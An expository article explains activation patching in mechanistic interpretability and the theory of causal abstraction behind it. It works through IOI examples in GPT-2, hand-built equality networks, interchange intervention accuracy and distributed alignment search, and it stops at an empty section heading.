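# What Activation Patching Measures: Causal Abstraction as a Theory of the Method

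## What activation patching is and why its readings need a theory

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding out how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and records how the output changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks through their internal parts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) consider activation patching and its derivatives the field's standard way of deciding which parts are responsible for a behaviour.

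The experiment is easy to run but hard to interpret. If the output changes, the copied state made a difference to it on those two inputs. Researchers usually publish stronger claims, either that a certain share of the behaviour runs through this state or that the state stores a quantity an algorithm needs, such as which name appeared twice in a sentence. One number cannot establish all of these different claims. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when patching results show that a network implements a stated algorithm.

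### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks studied this way are transformers, the design behind current language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because so much patching work has used it. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token position, it builds up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, over 12 layers. Each layer adds to the vector and passes on the running sum, which is called the residual stream.

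Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the residual stream at the current one. Only heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer, 144 in all. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") is a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the state h at one position after layer l is

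h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the summed output of the layer's heads and m(l) the output of its MLP. At the end the network turns the residual stream at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to sum to one gives the probabilities of the next token. Any value that the network computes along the way is an activation.

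A site is a place where the researcher replaces a state. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the usual choices: a single neuron (one coordinate of a vector), an attention head, the whole output of a layer, or a subspace of that output. The subspace needs a little geometry. A direction v is a vector of length one, and the projection of a state x on v is the single number v·x, which measures how far x extends along v. To patch only along v, the researcher keeps x and exchanges that one number for its value in the source state s:

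x_new = x + (v·s − v·x) v.

With x = (3, 1), s = (1, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projections of x and s onto v are 2.6 and 4.6, and the patched state is (4.2, 2.6). The patched state matches s along v and x at right angles to v. This method is called subspace patching, whereas whole-state patching replaces everything at the site. Meaningful directions often do not line up with single neurons, so the researcher needs another method to find v.

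### One patch, step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A short algorithm can solve the task by collecting the names in the sentence, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Over 100,000 such prompts, the network scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". These results don't show whether the network uses anything like the short algorithm.

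Patching needs a second prompt that differs from the first in the feature being studied. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change the repeated name, so the prompt becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

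1. Run the network on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and note the logits of "Mary" and "John".
3. Choose a site, for instance the output of one attention head at the final token, "to".
4. Run the network on the altered prompt again. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite the state there with the one from step 1. Everything later in the network computes from this mixture.
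5. Compare the two logits with those from step 2.
6. Repeat for every other site of interest.

Here the researcher intervenes on the run on the altered prompt, called the base run, using a state from the run on the original prompt, called the source run. This is denoising, which tests whether one state from the original run restores the original answer. Noising instead puts a state from the altered run into the original run, to test whether the model stops giving the original answer.

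The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17.0 | 13.5 | +3.5 |
| Altered prompt | 13.5 | 17.0 | −3.5 |
| Denoising (altered prompt, one state from the original) | 15.0 | 15.7 | −0.7 |
| Noising (original prompt, one state from the altered) | 16.2 | 14.1 | +2.1 |

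Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The denoising patch moves the logit difference by 2.8 out of 7, a score of 0.4. The noising patch moves it by 1.4 out of 7, a score of 0.2. The two scores can differ because the procedures measure different quantities.

Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as mechanisms that make any name likely at this point in the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give another reason to prefer the logit difference to probability. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component tends to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on where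 it started. They also warn that the score can rise when a patch has restored nothing. If a patch damages the computation so much that both names get equal logits, the logit difference rises from −3.5 to 0 and the score is 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this.

The altered prompt matters as much as the measure. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that it "essentially defines the task". Both prompts above contain a repeated name, so a site whose state depends only on whether a name repeats is in the same state in both runs, and patching it has no effect. If "Charlie" replaces the second "John", no name repeats, and patching the same site may have a large effect.

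### Interventions and correlations

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that fixes the variable's value given the values of the others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and whose weights and code supply the mechanisms. A patch is a hard intervention that sets the site to the value it takes on the source input. *Causal Abstraction* calls this an interchange intervention and proposes treating "activation patch" as a synonym.

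The older alternative is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from recorded activations. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that anything later in the network uses them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. On the philosophical accounts they draw on, a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Probes provide evidence only about the first condition.

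In an early experiment, reported in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single noun, such as "plants" and "flowers", and some pairs contained "not", which reverses the answer. An algorithm for this task needs one intermediate variable: which noun is more general. Probes recovered that variable with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 places examined. BERT is unlikely to use the variable at all 34, and the probes could not show that it uses it at any of them. Showing that required interventions.

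Networks are unusually well suited to interventions because a researcher can run the same network on the same sentence with and without a patch. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this removes the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that a doctor, for example, cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

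### Three readings of one result

Suppose a denoising patch on the IOI pair scores 0.4. The most cautious conclusion is that the site matters for these two prompts, in the sense that exchanging its state moves the output towards "Mary". This relevance reading assumes little beyond a correctly executed patch and a measure that damage alone cannot raise. It covers only the prompts the researcher tried and does not describe what the state contains.

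Even at this level, a null result is easy to misread. The patched site may hold relevant information that affects the output only in combination with a second state, which the patch left at its altered value. An unchanged output therefore does not establish that the information "was encoded elsewhere", as claimed in *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this failure for denoising and its counterpart for noising, where a second copy of the information preserves the answer.

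A stronger claim is that 40% of the effect of changing the prompt passes through the site. Vig and colleagues brought this idea of measuring a share of the effect to language-model research from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of a cause's effect travels through an intermediate variable. Their example was gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the change from the first ratio to the second. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value with "nurse". On one set of pronoun sentences, patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144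 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the same framework to factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), the vectors that enter the first layer, instead of writing an altered prompt. They then restored single states from the undisturbed run, and called the method causal tracing. The name has since spread to denoising in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it.

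Reading a score as a site's share of an effect assumes a scale on which shares make sense. Converting the logit differences in the table into the probability of "Mary" as against "John" lowers the denoising score from 0.40 to 0.32 and the noising score from 0.20 to 0.08, even though the runs are the same. The reading also assumes that effects add up, so that whatever does not pass through the site passes around it. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total on their data, but they called this surprising in a nonlinear network, and it is not guaranteed elsewhere. If noising and denoising give different scores for one site, its share is not well defined until we specify which quantity we mean.

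The strongest conclusion is that the site holds a particular variable of an algorithm, such as the identity of the repeated name. The IOI pair above cannot establish this variable reading, however high the score, because two variables change between its prompts and either would explain the result. The repeated name changes from John to Mary, and its position changes from second-mentioned to first-mentioned. The source prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" separates the two variables, because John is still the repeated name but is now mentioned first. We can patch the site from this run into the run on the original prompt. If the state stands for the repeated name, it still stands for John, and the output should remain "Mary". If it stands for the position, the network should now treat the first-mentioned name as the repeated one. That name is Mary in the original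 prompt, so the output should switch to "John".

A hypothesis about a variable thus predicts the result of every patch between inputs in its range, including the patches that should change nothing. Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested their hypothesis about BERT in this way, in the same month of 2020 that Vig and colleagues' paper appeared. They chose one site and ran about 7 million interchange interventions there, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. In four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, every swap of states had the effect that the algorithm predicted. If the swaps had acted at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 members would have been less than one hundred-millionth. However, a search picked out the subsets after the experiments had run, and the largest covers less than 4% of the 2,678 examples. The results therefore support little more than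 the phrase "partially embed" in the paper's title.

Researchers who used the method themselves described it as "not yet formally grounded". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) supplied definitions of models and interventions that the later theory of causal abstraction builds on. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. The variable reading therefore requires someone to write down the algorithm, say which site stands for which variable, and specify which inputs and interventions "always" covers. Even then, a different algorithm or assignment of sites to variables might pass the same tests.

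In each of the eight cases that follow, researchers patched a network and drew a conclusion about how it works. We ask which of the three readings their measurements support.

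## A hand-built network that tests equality: the definition of causal abstraction

The first case is a network small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, chose its weights so that it would carry out a particular algorithm. We therefore know the right conclusion beforehand, which we don't with a trained network, and can check which patching experiments lead to it.

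The task is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs, (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and the answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. With zeros and ones as inputs, (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) are "true" and (0, 0, 1, 0) is "false". Psychologists give a version with pictures to animals and infants because it requires comparing the relation within one pair to the relation within the other. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

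### The algorithm and the network

Write eq(a, b) for the function that is 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise. The algorithm makes three comparisons:

B1 = eq(x1, x2)
B2 = eq(x3, x4)
C = eq(B1, B2)

The network has to get by with weighted sums and the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which turns negative numbers into zero. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

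Unit 3 is active when x3 is larger than x4, unit 4 when x4 is larger, and neither when the two are equal. The sum q = h3 + h4 is therefore the distance between x3 and x4, and p = h1 + h2 is the distance between x1 and x2. A second hidden layer computes

g1 = ReLU(p − q), g2 = ReLU(q − p), g3 = p, g4 = q,

and the output is

y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99 g3 − 0.99 g4).

An output of 0 counts as "true" and anything above 0 as "false". If both pairs are equal, every term is zero and so is y. If exactly one pair is unequal, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both are unequal, g1 and g2 are 0, the sum is −1.98, and ReLU turns it into 0. The two weights must be negative, because with weights of +0.99 the output would be "false" whenever both pairs were unequal. Geiger and colleagues work through a larger network of the same design in *Causal Abstraction*, and it also subtracts the corresponding terms.

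The network gives the right answer on all 16 binary inputs, but not on all real-valued inputs. For example, both pairs in (1, 0, 0.001, 0) are unequal, but y is about 0.008 and the network gives the wrong answer, "false". Our conclusions about this network and the algorithm will therefore hold only for binary inputs.

### Two routes to the same state

A causal model M = (V, F) has variables V and mechanisms F, and M_i is the same model after a hard intervention i. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can compute the values one after another, and Run(M) is the complete list of them. Supplying an input is itself a hard intervention. If we give the algorithm the input (0, 0, 1, 0) and also set B2 to 1, the run yields B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1, even though x3 and x4 differ.

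To compare a low-level model L (the network) with a high-level model H (the algorithm) we need two translations. One, τ, turns complete states of L into complete states of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left we intervene on the network, run it, and map the result up to the algorithm. On the right we map the intervention up first and then run the algorithm. The two routes must end in the same state.

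Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* to define when two scientific descriptions of the same system agree about the effects of interventions. For example, a gas can be described by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. Because the paper's models include random influences, the two routes must yield the same probability distribution. The paper also requires ω to preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold of their translations.

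Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Some dietary experiments found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the reverse. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Two diets can raise the sum by the same amount and have opposite effects. Adding LDL and HDL together discards a difference that the outcome depends on, so no mechanism from the total to heart disease can make both routes agree.

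The condition catches that mistake, but it is too weak on its own. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, constructed pairs of models that satisfy it but have little in common. In one pair, X2 copies X1 in the first model, and the two variables are unrelated in the second. Suppose we may set only X1 in the first model, and in the second may only set both variables together, to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first. If no interventions are allowed, even two completely unrelated models can pass. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case where a high-level model still passes after losing one of its causal links. In patching, too, almost any algorithm fits if we allow few enough interventions or choose a convenient enough translation of them.

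Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in steps. They first required that τ reach every high-level state and that τ alone determine ω, the translation of interventions, so that nobody can choose ω to suit the result. Strong abstraction also requires every hard intervention on the high-level model to have a counterpart in the low-level model. Constructive abstraction, the strictest notion and the one interpretability researchers adopted, also specifies the form τ must take.

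We divide the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, with one cell Π_X for each high-level variable X and a leftover cell, possibly empty, for variables to ignore. For each X, we choose a map π_X from states of its cell to values of X. The cells and their maps together are the alignment map. They determine τ, which applies each π_X to its own cell, and ω, which translates an intervention only if it fixes whole cells. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment if it is an exact transformation of L under the resulting τ and ω.

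Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions in which no grouping of low-level variables matches the high-level variables, so the conjecture can hold only if the technical conditions exclude them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats strong abstraction as the "vanilla" case of the theory. The difference between strong and constructive abstraction matters for trained networks, where there may be no grouping of neurons that matches the high-level variables until a researcher has found the right directions.

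### One aligned patch, and a misleading one

The hand-built network needs no new directions. Its alignment map assigns each input to itself, B1 to units 1 and 2, B2 to units 3 and 4, and C to y, and it ignores the second hidden layer. The map for B1 gives 1 if h1 = h2 and 0 otherwise, and the map for B2 does the same with h3 and h4. The map for C gives 1 if y ≤ 0.

Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here, we first drop the second hidden layer and let y depend directly on the first. We then treat h3 and h4 as a single variable, whose value on binary inputs can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Finally, we merge values by mapping (0, 0) to "equal" and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "unequal". Merging the values is the bold part of the hypothesis because it implies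 that nothing later in the network depends on which of x3 and x4 was larger, and patching can refute that.

With (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the algorithm returns "false". The network's first hidden layer is also (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives y = 0.01, so the network returns "false" too. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the source, every hidden unit is 0. Copying units 3 and 4 from the source run into the base run changes the first hidden layer to (0, 0, 0, 0), so y falls to 0 and the network returns "true". The matching intervention on the algorithm sets B2 to its source value, 1. B1 is already 1, so C becomes 1, which agrees with the network's result.

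The table shows more patches into the same base run. Its last column gives the algorithm's answer when B2 is set to its value on the source.

| Units patched | Source | First hidden layer after the patch | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | true | true |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | false | false |
| 3 only | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | true | true |
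| 3 only | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | true | false |
| 4 only | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.02 | false | false |

Unit 3 alone does not store whether the second pair is equal, but a single patch can make it look as if it does. With the source (1, 1, 1, 1), patching unit 3 turns "false" into "true", exactly as it should if unit 3 stored that variable. In the terms of the previous section, this denoising patch restores the whole effect. The source (0, 0, 0, 1) shows the problem. The second pair is unequal in both runs, so if unit 3 stored the variable, patching it would not change the answer. Instead the answer flips, because unit 3 carried the difference in the base run and unit 4 carried it in the source run. Copying only unit 3 removes the base run's difference without bringing in the source run's.

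We could have ruled out unit 3 without patching. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build the maps for intermediate variables from ordinary runs. They map a cell's state on each input to the high-level variable's value on the same input. If two inputs produce the same state but different high-level values, no map exists and the alignment fails. Unit 3 is 0 both when x3 = x4 and when x4 is larger, so its state doesn't determine whether x3 and x4 are equal.

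Patching unit 3 alone is like setting one vote in Beckers and Halpern's election example. Ninety-nine voters fall into three groups, and the high-level model contains only each group's total vote. Setting all the votes in a group translates into setting that group's total, but setting only voter 3's vote has no translation because it doesn't determine any group's total.

Unit 3 can still be a valid unit to study. The relevance reading is true of it, since exchanging its state changes the output. It also fits a finer algorithm, with one variable for "x3 is larger" and another for "x4 is larger", in which a pair is equal when both variables are 0. That algorithm predicts every row of the table. The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the algorithm under test, and if a researcher reports a patch at a site without naming a high-level variable, readers can't tell whether the site is too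 small. A site can also be too large. If we patch the whole first hidden layer to test B2, we also copy in the source's B1, and the network gives the source's answer.

In the last row of the table, patching unit 4 alone leaves units 3 and 4 both at 1. No binary input produces this state, since x3 and x4 cannot each be the larger. The map for B2 compares the two units, so it would label this state "equal", but the rest of the network processes it as "unequal". (A map that labels a state "equal" only when both units are 0 would agree with the original on every real input and label this state correctly.) Beckers and Halpern required each map to cover all states of its cell, whereas Geiger and colleagues allow a map to be undefined on states that no input produces. With such a map, the example satisfies the definition, but the claim covers only states the network reaches on some input.

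### How many patches "implements" requires

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* turned constructive abstraction into a test for neural networks. Its running example is a network that adds three digits, x + y + z, with the hypothesis that one site holds the intermediate sum S = x + y. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), a patch at that site should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis predicts an output for every pair of base and source inputs, and digits from 0 to 9 give a million pairs. Testing the site that supposedly holds z takes another million patches. If all of these patches succeed, the source's z never affects the output through the site for S. This shows something a probe cannot, that the network uses no information about z from that site, even though the site's state may correlate with z.

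Testing each intermediate variable separately leaves joint interventions untested, although *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* concludes, in an informal account, that no interventions remain. Suppose we add a site to the equality network that keeps its own copies of B1 and B2 and reverses the answer only when both pairs of hidden units disagree with those copies. A patch at units 3 and 4 alone never triggers the reversal, because units 1 and 2 still agree with their copy. The same is true of a patch at units 1 and 2 alone, so every patch at a single variable gives the predicted output. If we patch both pairs at once, from sources that change both values, the network gives the wrong answer. Only joint patches reveal that the output depends on the input by a route missing from the algorithm.

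The 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, includes joint patches in its example. Each input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. Checking the abstraction takes 81 runs without a patch, 6,561 pairs of base and source for each of the two intermediate variables, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for the joint patches. Code that Geiger and colleagues published with the paper confirms that the network and the algorithm agree. For the smaller network with binary inputs, the corresponding numbers are 16, 256 and 4,096. The joint patches in that smaller network happen to be redundant, because the output depends only on the first hidden layer, and a patch at one variable can already produce every state that a joint patch produces. This redundancy is not guaranteed in a network with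 routes around the patched sites, such as the residual stream of a transformer.

A network implements an algorithm only if the two agree after every aligned intervention, including joint ones. They must agree on all the algorithm's variables, because the equation compares complete states. If the algorithm computes D from B, for example, setting the network's site for B must correctly change the site for D as well as the final answer.

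Correct answers on ordinary inputs are a much weaker test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network for the logical "and" of two binary inputs. One unit computes 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2, another computes 0.05 x1 + 0.5 x2, and the network answers "true" if the two add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The obvious hypothesis is that the units stand for x1 and x2. To test it, we copy the value of the unit for x1 from a run on the source (1, 0) into a run on the base (0, 1). Under the hypothesis, both variables are now 1 and the answer should be "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the network answers "false". On the input (1, 1), each unit also gets 0.05 from the other's input, which brings the sum to 1.05, and the patched run lacks both of these terms.

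### Partial agreement

Of the 32 possible patches on this network, 26 match the algorithm. The proportion, here 81.25%, is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For one high-level variable X and n possible inputs,

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which the outputs match) / n²,

where b is the base and s the source, and the outputs are those of the network with the cell of X patched from s and of the algorithm with X set to its value on s. If the network's output is a list of scores, a further rule, such as taking the highest, converts it into an answer of the algorithm. When base and source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

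An IIA of 1 over all pairs means that the outputs agree on every patch of that variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues hold that a higher IIA gives us more licence to reason about the algorithm instead of the network. But a network or site that ignores the variable can still score well above 0. For the "and" network, the algorithm predicts "false" after 24 of the 32 patches, so a network that always output "false" would score 75%. The actual network gets two of the eight patches that should produce "true" right. In the equality network, unit 3 alone as the site for B2 scores 68.75% over all 256 pairs, while a unit with no effect would score 50%. Units 3 and 4 together score 100%. An IIA of 70% or 80% may thus come from a site that holds half a variable, and we can't tell from the IIA alone which patches failed.

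Researchers can also respond to a low score by changing the network. *Inducing Causal Structure* mainly proposes training the network on patches, with the algorithm's answer as the target. After one such training step on the "and" network, all 32 patches matched.

IIA belongs to a larger family of measures. *Causal Abstraction* defines the degree to which H approximates L as

S [ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P.

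Here Sim compares the states at the ends of the two routes, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic, such as the average, that summarises the results. IIA is the case where S is the average and Sim is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise.

Each of the three choices can change the conclusion. Geiger and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds numbers after cutting them down to multiples of ten. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest error is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which introduced the graded notion, uses the largest error over all interventions, so the result can depend on a single bad intervention that might barely change an average. Nobody can try all pairs of inputs to a language model, so researchers estimate IIA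 from a sample, and their claim is relative to the distribution P. If we had sampled only bases and sources with x3 ≥ x4 for the equality network, unit 3 would have scored 100%.

### Patching, mediation analysis and path patching in these terms

An ordinary activation patch produces the left-hand side of the equation, and the theory provides the right-hand side, which is the expected output. Patching from the source (0, 0, 0, 1) refuted the hypothesis about unit 3 only because, under the algorithm, the output should not have changed.

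Causal mediation analysis, which gave rise to the share reading, uses the same interventions. Write Y(x) for the output on input x, and Y(x, Z from x′) for the output on x when the site Z has its value from x′. Then

total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)
indirect effect through Z = Y(x, Z from x′) − Y(x)
direct effect = Y(x′, Z from x) − Y(x).

Z mediates the effect completely if the indirect effect equals the total effect. Geiger and colleagues show that this holds for all inputs exactly when the network can be abstracted to a three-variable chain, input → Z → output, with no direct arrow from input to output. We build this chain by dropping and merging variables, but we do not merge any values, so Z keeps every state it has in the network. Even complete mediation therefore does not tell us what Z represents. When we interpret Z as a particular variable, we also merge some of its values, such as by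 treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike, and each merger adds predictions that can fail.

The equality network also shows how an algorithm can explain direct and indirect effects that don't sum to the total effect. Let x be (0, 0, 1, 0) and x′ be (1, 0, 1, 1), and let Z be units 3 and 4. Only the first pair is equal in x and only the second is equal in x′, so for both inputs the answer is "false" and y is 0.01. The total effect is therefore 0. The indirect effect is −0.01, because changing only the second pair makes both pairs equal. The direct effect is also −0.01, because changing only the first pair makes both unequal. These two effects sum to −0.02, and because the total effect is 0, it makes no sense to ask what share of it passes through Z. The algorithm explains this discrepancy, which the mediation figures only record. C depends on whether B1 and B2 agree, so changing either one reverses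 the answer and changing both restores it.

Path patching targets the connections between components. To find what units 3 and 4 contribute through the second-layer unit g2 alone, we run the base with units 3 and 4 set to their source values and record the value of g2. Then we run the base again with units 3 and 4 at their base values and set only g2 to the recorded value. *Causal Abstraction* calls this a recursive interchange intervention, in which the copied value itself comes from a run with an intervention. If other components lie between the sending units and the receiving unit, we can hold them at their base values during the first run so that the change reaches the receiving unit only by the chosen path.

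With base (0, 0, 1, 0) and source (1, 1, 1, 1), patching the path through g2 lowers the sum entering the last ReLU by 1, from 0.01 to −0.99, and the answer changes to "true". Patching the path through g4 raises the same sum by 0.99, and the answer stays "false". Ordinary patching of units 3 and 4 combines the two changes, for a total of −0.01. Path patching therefore reveals two large, nearly opposite contributions behind a small total. But the algorithm represents all the paths together with a single arrow from B2 to C, and it has no variable for g2 or g4. No input produces a second layer with g2 at 1 and g4 at 0, and the algorithm gives no prediction for that state. A path patch can be evidence for an arrow in a high-level model only if the alignment maps both the sender and the receiver to variables of that model.

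## Trained networks with distributed variables: distributed alignment search

In the hand-built equality network, we knew which hidden units represented each variable. In a trained network we have no such guarantee, and a variable may be spread over hundreds of neurons that also contribute to other variables. Swapping single neurons then copies only part of each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap instead of assuming that they coincide with neurons.

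### A variable that no single neuron holds

Their illustration is another tiny network for the logical "and" of two binary inputs. Its hidden units are

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden state is just the input vector turned by 20°.

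Suppose h1 stands for x1. The base (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying h1 from the source makes the sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The algorithm predicts "true", because both variables are now 1. If we first rotate the two hidden states back by 20°, their coordinates are x1 and x2. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate the result forward again. This gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

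With the rotation, all 32 patches of a single variable match the algorithm, compared with 30 (an IIA of 94%) without it. A researcher who saw only the 94% might well accept neurons as the right units and attribute the two failures to noise.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that suitable directions exist in large networks. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the term became popular in machine learning after Elhage and colleagues claimed in 2022 that neural networks represent features of the input "as directions in activation space". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a formal version in which each concept has its own vector and the hidden state is their sum, h = c1 + … + cn. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ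 in which representations they treat as the same. DAS relies on a fairly strong version, which requires that the values of a variable differ only within some linear subspace and that whatever a patch should leave unchanged be orthogonal to that subspace.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Let h_b and h_s be the states at one site in the base run and the source run, each a list of d numbers. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects vectors without changing lengths or angles, so that its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. A distributed interchange intervention has three steps:

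1. Rotate both states: y_b = R h_b and y_s = R h_s.
2. Build y_new from the first k coordinates of y_s and the remaining d − k coordinates of y_b.
3. Rotate back: h_new = Rᵀ y_new.

If A consists of the first k rows of R, the three steps amount to

h_new = h_b + AᵀA (h_s − h_b).

With k = 1 this is the formula for patching along one direction v, and with k = d it is whole-state patching. If R is the identity, the patch swaps neurons. The product AᵀA depends only on the subspace that the k rows span, so any choice of axes for that subspace gives the same patch. The method can therefore find a subspace for a variable but can't single out directions within it. A second variable gets its own block of coordinates, whose values may come from a second source.

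### How DAS learns the rotation

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only R changes.

1. Write down a candidate high-level model, and choose one of its variables X, a site and a number of directions k.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R.
3. Draw a base b and a source s. Run the high-level model on b with X set to its value on s. Its answer is the counterfactual label.
4. Run the network on both inputs, carry out the distributed swap, and record the probability p that the patched network gives to this label.
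5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, −log p summed over many pairs.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training. Then repeat for other sites, other values of k and rival high-level models.

In the equality task, let the base be (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F), and let X be the variable for whether the first pair is equal. Both inputs have the answer "false". With X set to its source value, both pairs count as unequal, so the counterfactual label is "true". A patch that only copied the source's answer would wrongly give "false".

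DAS uses the same loss that *Inducing Causal Structure* used to train a network to fit an algorithm, but changes the alignment map instead of the network. Since R can have millions of entries, a good score on the training pairs may reflect only the flexibility of the search, so the last step needs pairs that weren't used in training.

### Hierarchical equality in a trained network

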